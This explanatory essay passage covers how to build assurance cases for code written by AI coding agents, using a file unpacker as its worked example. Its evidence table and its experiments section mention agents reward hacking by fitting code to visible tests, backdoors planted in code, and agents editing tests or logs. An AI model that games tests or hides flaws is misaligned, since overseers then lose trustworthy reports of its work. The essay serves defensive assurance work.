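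TQL-5 looks more achievable for a reviewing model because it treats the tool as a black box and needs no information from its developer. The user states what the tool must do, shows that it does this in normal conditions and considers its known faults. However, the user has to state the job precisely. It is easy to test whether a tool reports every call to a forbidden function, but an ordinary program can do that job. Finding security flaws would be more useful, but no model finds them all, and one that finds 80% wouldn't justify dropping the other checks.

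DO-330 also allows a limited form of staged delegation. If the record of a tool qualified at TQL-5 shows that a later check has never found an error, the tool's user can propose dropping that check and raising the tool to TQL-4.

Recent proposals for using language models in regulated software mostly rely on checking the output. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose that a team define the required properties of a result before the model starts, and check the result before it enters the official version of the software. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports on a pilot at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, where developers used a coding assistant's verification function more than any other, including on existing code. They didn't fully trust the assistant's output despite its good scores.

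### Claims, evidence and doubts

The owner of a website has no list of objectives like the one in the aviation standards, but can write an assurance case. This is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to the known doubts. Engineers call the argument a safety case when the claim is about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

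An assurance case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that no upload can write a file outside its folder, and the evidence is that the operating system blocked a test program that tried to. The argument is that the program that unpacks uploads runs under the same restrictions, so the operating system would block it too. Writing this argument down shows that it depends on nobody changing the restrictions after the test.

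OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the guidelines, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

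OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case that a model won't break into other companies' systems during training provides very little evidence about the code it later writes for customers.

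The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about enumerating risks, since a case can have a good answer to every risk on its list and still fail because of one that nobody listed. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It says a case should still be clear and checkable, and ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

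### The trust profile

The same code may need different evidence depending on how people use it. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, propose describing each case of reliance with a trust profile, which answers three questions:

- Who relies on the agent? The three scenarios are an individual developer, another agent and an organisation.
- How do they rely on it? The four configurations are assistive (a person decides), delegated (the agent acts with little human control), process (the work goes through repeated rounds of testing and revision) and propagated (others build on the artifact afterwards).
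- What needs evidence? The five properties are whether the work does its job, whether it fits the actual project, whether people can check it, whether the agent behaves consistently, and how bad a failure would be, including how easily people could notice and reverse it.

Suppose an agent writes a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch first, it matters most that the patch is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent installs it without review, the damage from a failure matters more, because nobody may notice a mistake until the program is in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will make the next such decision alone.

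Some properties also depend on others. For example, checking one run of an agent is not very informative if the next run may differ. This matters less for the unpacker, because the owner checks the code and then keeps it.

For merged changes, the profile lists evidence an organisation should provide, such as a way to roll them back. But the framework barely covers attackers, and a rollback can't undo a theft. It includes the severity of a security failure but treats prevention separately. The configurations also overlap, because each describes one end of a scale. For example, the unpacker is both delegated and propagated, although the paper's worked examples give each relationship only one configuration.

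Pranav V and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say they make no empirical claim. They leave open whether the five properties are enough, and they haven't tested whether developers who write a profile choose better evidence. In the meantime, the owner can use the profile as a checklist.

### Which evidence covers which failure

The profile's properties describe the agent's work and the effects of a failure. To choose evidence, the owner also needs to know what each kind can establish about each way the delegation could go wrong:

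| Evidence | Honest mistake in the code | Reward hacking | Planted flaw | Harm while the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the model | Almost nothing | How often testers caught the model cheating | Testers found no sabotage, but a backdoor may remain | How often testers saw the model break rules |
| Tests | The program is right on the tested inputs | Held-out tests show if it works beyond the tests the agent saw | The tested inputs didn't set off a flaw that the tests could detect | Nothing |
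| Machine-checked proof | The program has the proved property on every input | The same, if the agent didn't choose or weaken the statement | No flaw in the proved code can break that property | Nothing |
| Review of the code | The reader found no mistake | The code isn't an obvious shortcut, such as a table of answers | The reader saw nothing suspicious | Nothing |
| Records of origin | Which source the program came from, not whether it is right | What the agent did to the code and the tests | Nobody swapped the program after the build | What the agent did, once it has done it |
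| Sandbox around the agent | Nothing | The agent couldn't reach tests kept outside it | Nothing about the finished code | The agent couldn't reach anything outside it |
| Sandbox around the program | A mistake can't directly affect anything outside it | The same | The same | Nothing |
| Record of past success | A bound on the rate of mistakes that people notice | A bound only if audits would reveal it | Almost nothing | A bound on the rate of incidents that people notice |

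Each entry assumes that the evidence is sound. For instance, a proof needs a correct checker, and a sandbox needs correct settings. No entry shows that the owner asked for the right program.

### An assurance case for the unpacker

Suppose the owner has collected most of this evidence and wants to decide whether to release the unpacker. The main claim is that this version is fit to unpack strangers' uploads on this server. The owner's six questions from the beginning turn into six supporting claims:

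1. Ordinary archives unpack correctly. The new program and the established `unzip` gave identical results on 30,000 past uploads. By the rule of three, they should disagree on at most about 0.01% of similar uploads, or one a day if the site receives 10,000. The doubts are that both programs may share an error and that future uploads may be different.
2. No archive can make the program write outside its folder. The operating system enforces this, and the owner has confirmed it with a test program that tried to. The website also deletes symbolic links before it uses the files. The kernel could still have a flaw, or an update could reset the restrictions, so the owner repeats the test every time the server restarts.
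3. No archive can exhaust the server. Each one gets at most 1 gigabyte of disk space, 30 seconds and a fixed amount of memory. But a thousand archives could still fill a terabyte between them, so the owner adds a limit for the whole site. An attacker might use up that allowance and block everyone else's uploads.
4. Contradictory archives do no harm. The program rejects any archive that gives one file two names, and it rejected all the examples that a property-based test generated. Archives can contradict themselves in other ways, though, such as by giving a file two sizes.
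5. The program does nothing else. It has no network connection and can't open other files. A person and a model from another developer have read all of the code and found nothing suspicious. A well-hidden backdoor could still alter the files it unpacks, for example by changing the bank account number on one company's invoices.
6. The program on the server came from the code that the owner examined. Two computers built identical files from that code, and the file on the server matches them. Both used the same compiler, so a backdoor like Thompson's would have survived.

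The evidence for the second and third claims, and for much of the fifth, comes from the operating system and the owner's settings. If the agent later rewrites the unpacker, the owner can keep that evidence as long as the settings haven't changed, but must repeat the testing, reading and building for the new code.

The owner should then ask someone else to write a dissent, as in OpenAI's guidelines. That person might point out that none of the six claims covers a virus inside an ordinary archive. The unpacker would extract the infected file correctly, and an employee might then open it. The owner could add a virus scanner or a seventh claim, but checking only the original six claims would not have revealed the problem. The case covers only the finished program, so the agent's access while it works needs a separate argument.

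### When layers fail together

Several pieces of evidence can support the same claim. The owner has three that no file can leave the folder: a person has read the code, a fuzzer has failed to find an escape, and the operating system restricts the code.

Suppose tests, a proof and a reviewer each miss 20% of flaws. If they miss them independently, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each layer's misses, or 10% of all flaws, come from one misreading of the request that all three share. Each layer then misses about 11% of the remaining flaws, and the share that gets past all three is:

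0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 10%

This is about 13 times as many as with independent layers, and a fourth check based on the same misreading would still leave at least 10%.

This could happen if the agent repeated its `../` misreading in the code, the tests and the formal specification, and the reviewer relied on the agent's explanation. The operating system's restriction wouldn't fail for the same reason, because it is based on the folder the owner chose. But if the owner hadn't thought of symbolic links, both the request and the settings could fail to account for them.

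DO-330's explanatory notes cover this problem for cases where a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. Pothon reports that the notes suggest separate teams, separate development processes and different technical methods, and warn about shared components. For example, the new unpacker and `unzip` would produce the same wrong output if both used the same faulty decompression library. The notes also call for protection against interference by the unqualified tool. For a coding agent, this would mean keeping the tests and logs where the agent can't edit them.

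Other evidence depends on every step being sound. If the source code review, the build and the installation each have a 99% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, there is about a 97% chance that all three are sound.

Because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI now says it doesn't rely on sandboxing alone. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring while it trains a model, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls as the model gets wider access. The owner of the unpacker can't do much about the model's alignment, so they have more reason to put the restrictions around the program.

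### Experiments and field data

We also have to combine the evidence about agents in general, some of which seems to conflict. In the SpecBench and *Building to the Test* experiments, agents often passed the visible tests without delivering what the task required. But a study by He and colleagues found that the share of reverts at one company fell slightly while AI came to write most of its changes.

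Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. In the experiments, agents had to write whole programs or libraries, including an operating system kernel. The company's developers were mostly changing an existing codebase and could choose which work to give to an AI. An agent making a small change has fewer chances to build parts that don't fit together. The worst gaps in SpecBench were also much smaller on the smaller projects.

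Supervision also differed. In the experiments, the researchers scored the agent's work without anyone reviewing it first. At the company, people or an AI tool reviewed most changes, and developers left some unmerged. Those unmerged changes may have contained the same kinds of faults that the researchers counted in the experiments. METR's study of maintainers suggests how much careful review can filter out.

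The measures differ most, because the experiments count every failed held-out test, while reverts leave out faults that nobody noticed or that developers repaired. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and normally reverts 20. The next month, 50 changes are fitted to their tests, reviewers stop 20 of those, and users notice faults in six of the other 30. If developers repair four and revert two, reverts rise from 20 to 22, which could easily be chance. Pranav V and colleagues suggest tracking later reverts and amendments to estimate the harm from accepted patches. Counting amendments would include the four repairs, but still not the 24 faults that nobody noticed.

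So both results can be correct. A better comparison would take a random sample of merged changes from a real company and have independent testers write held-out tests for each one.

The field data are mildly reassuring about how the unpacker handles ordinary archives, because customers would soon complain about garbled photos, but they offer almost no reassurance about archives built to write files outside the folder.
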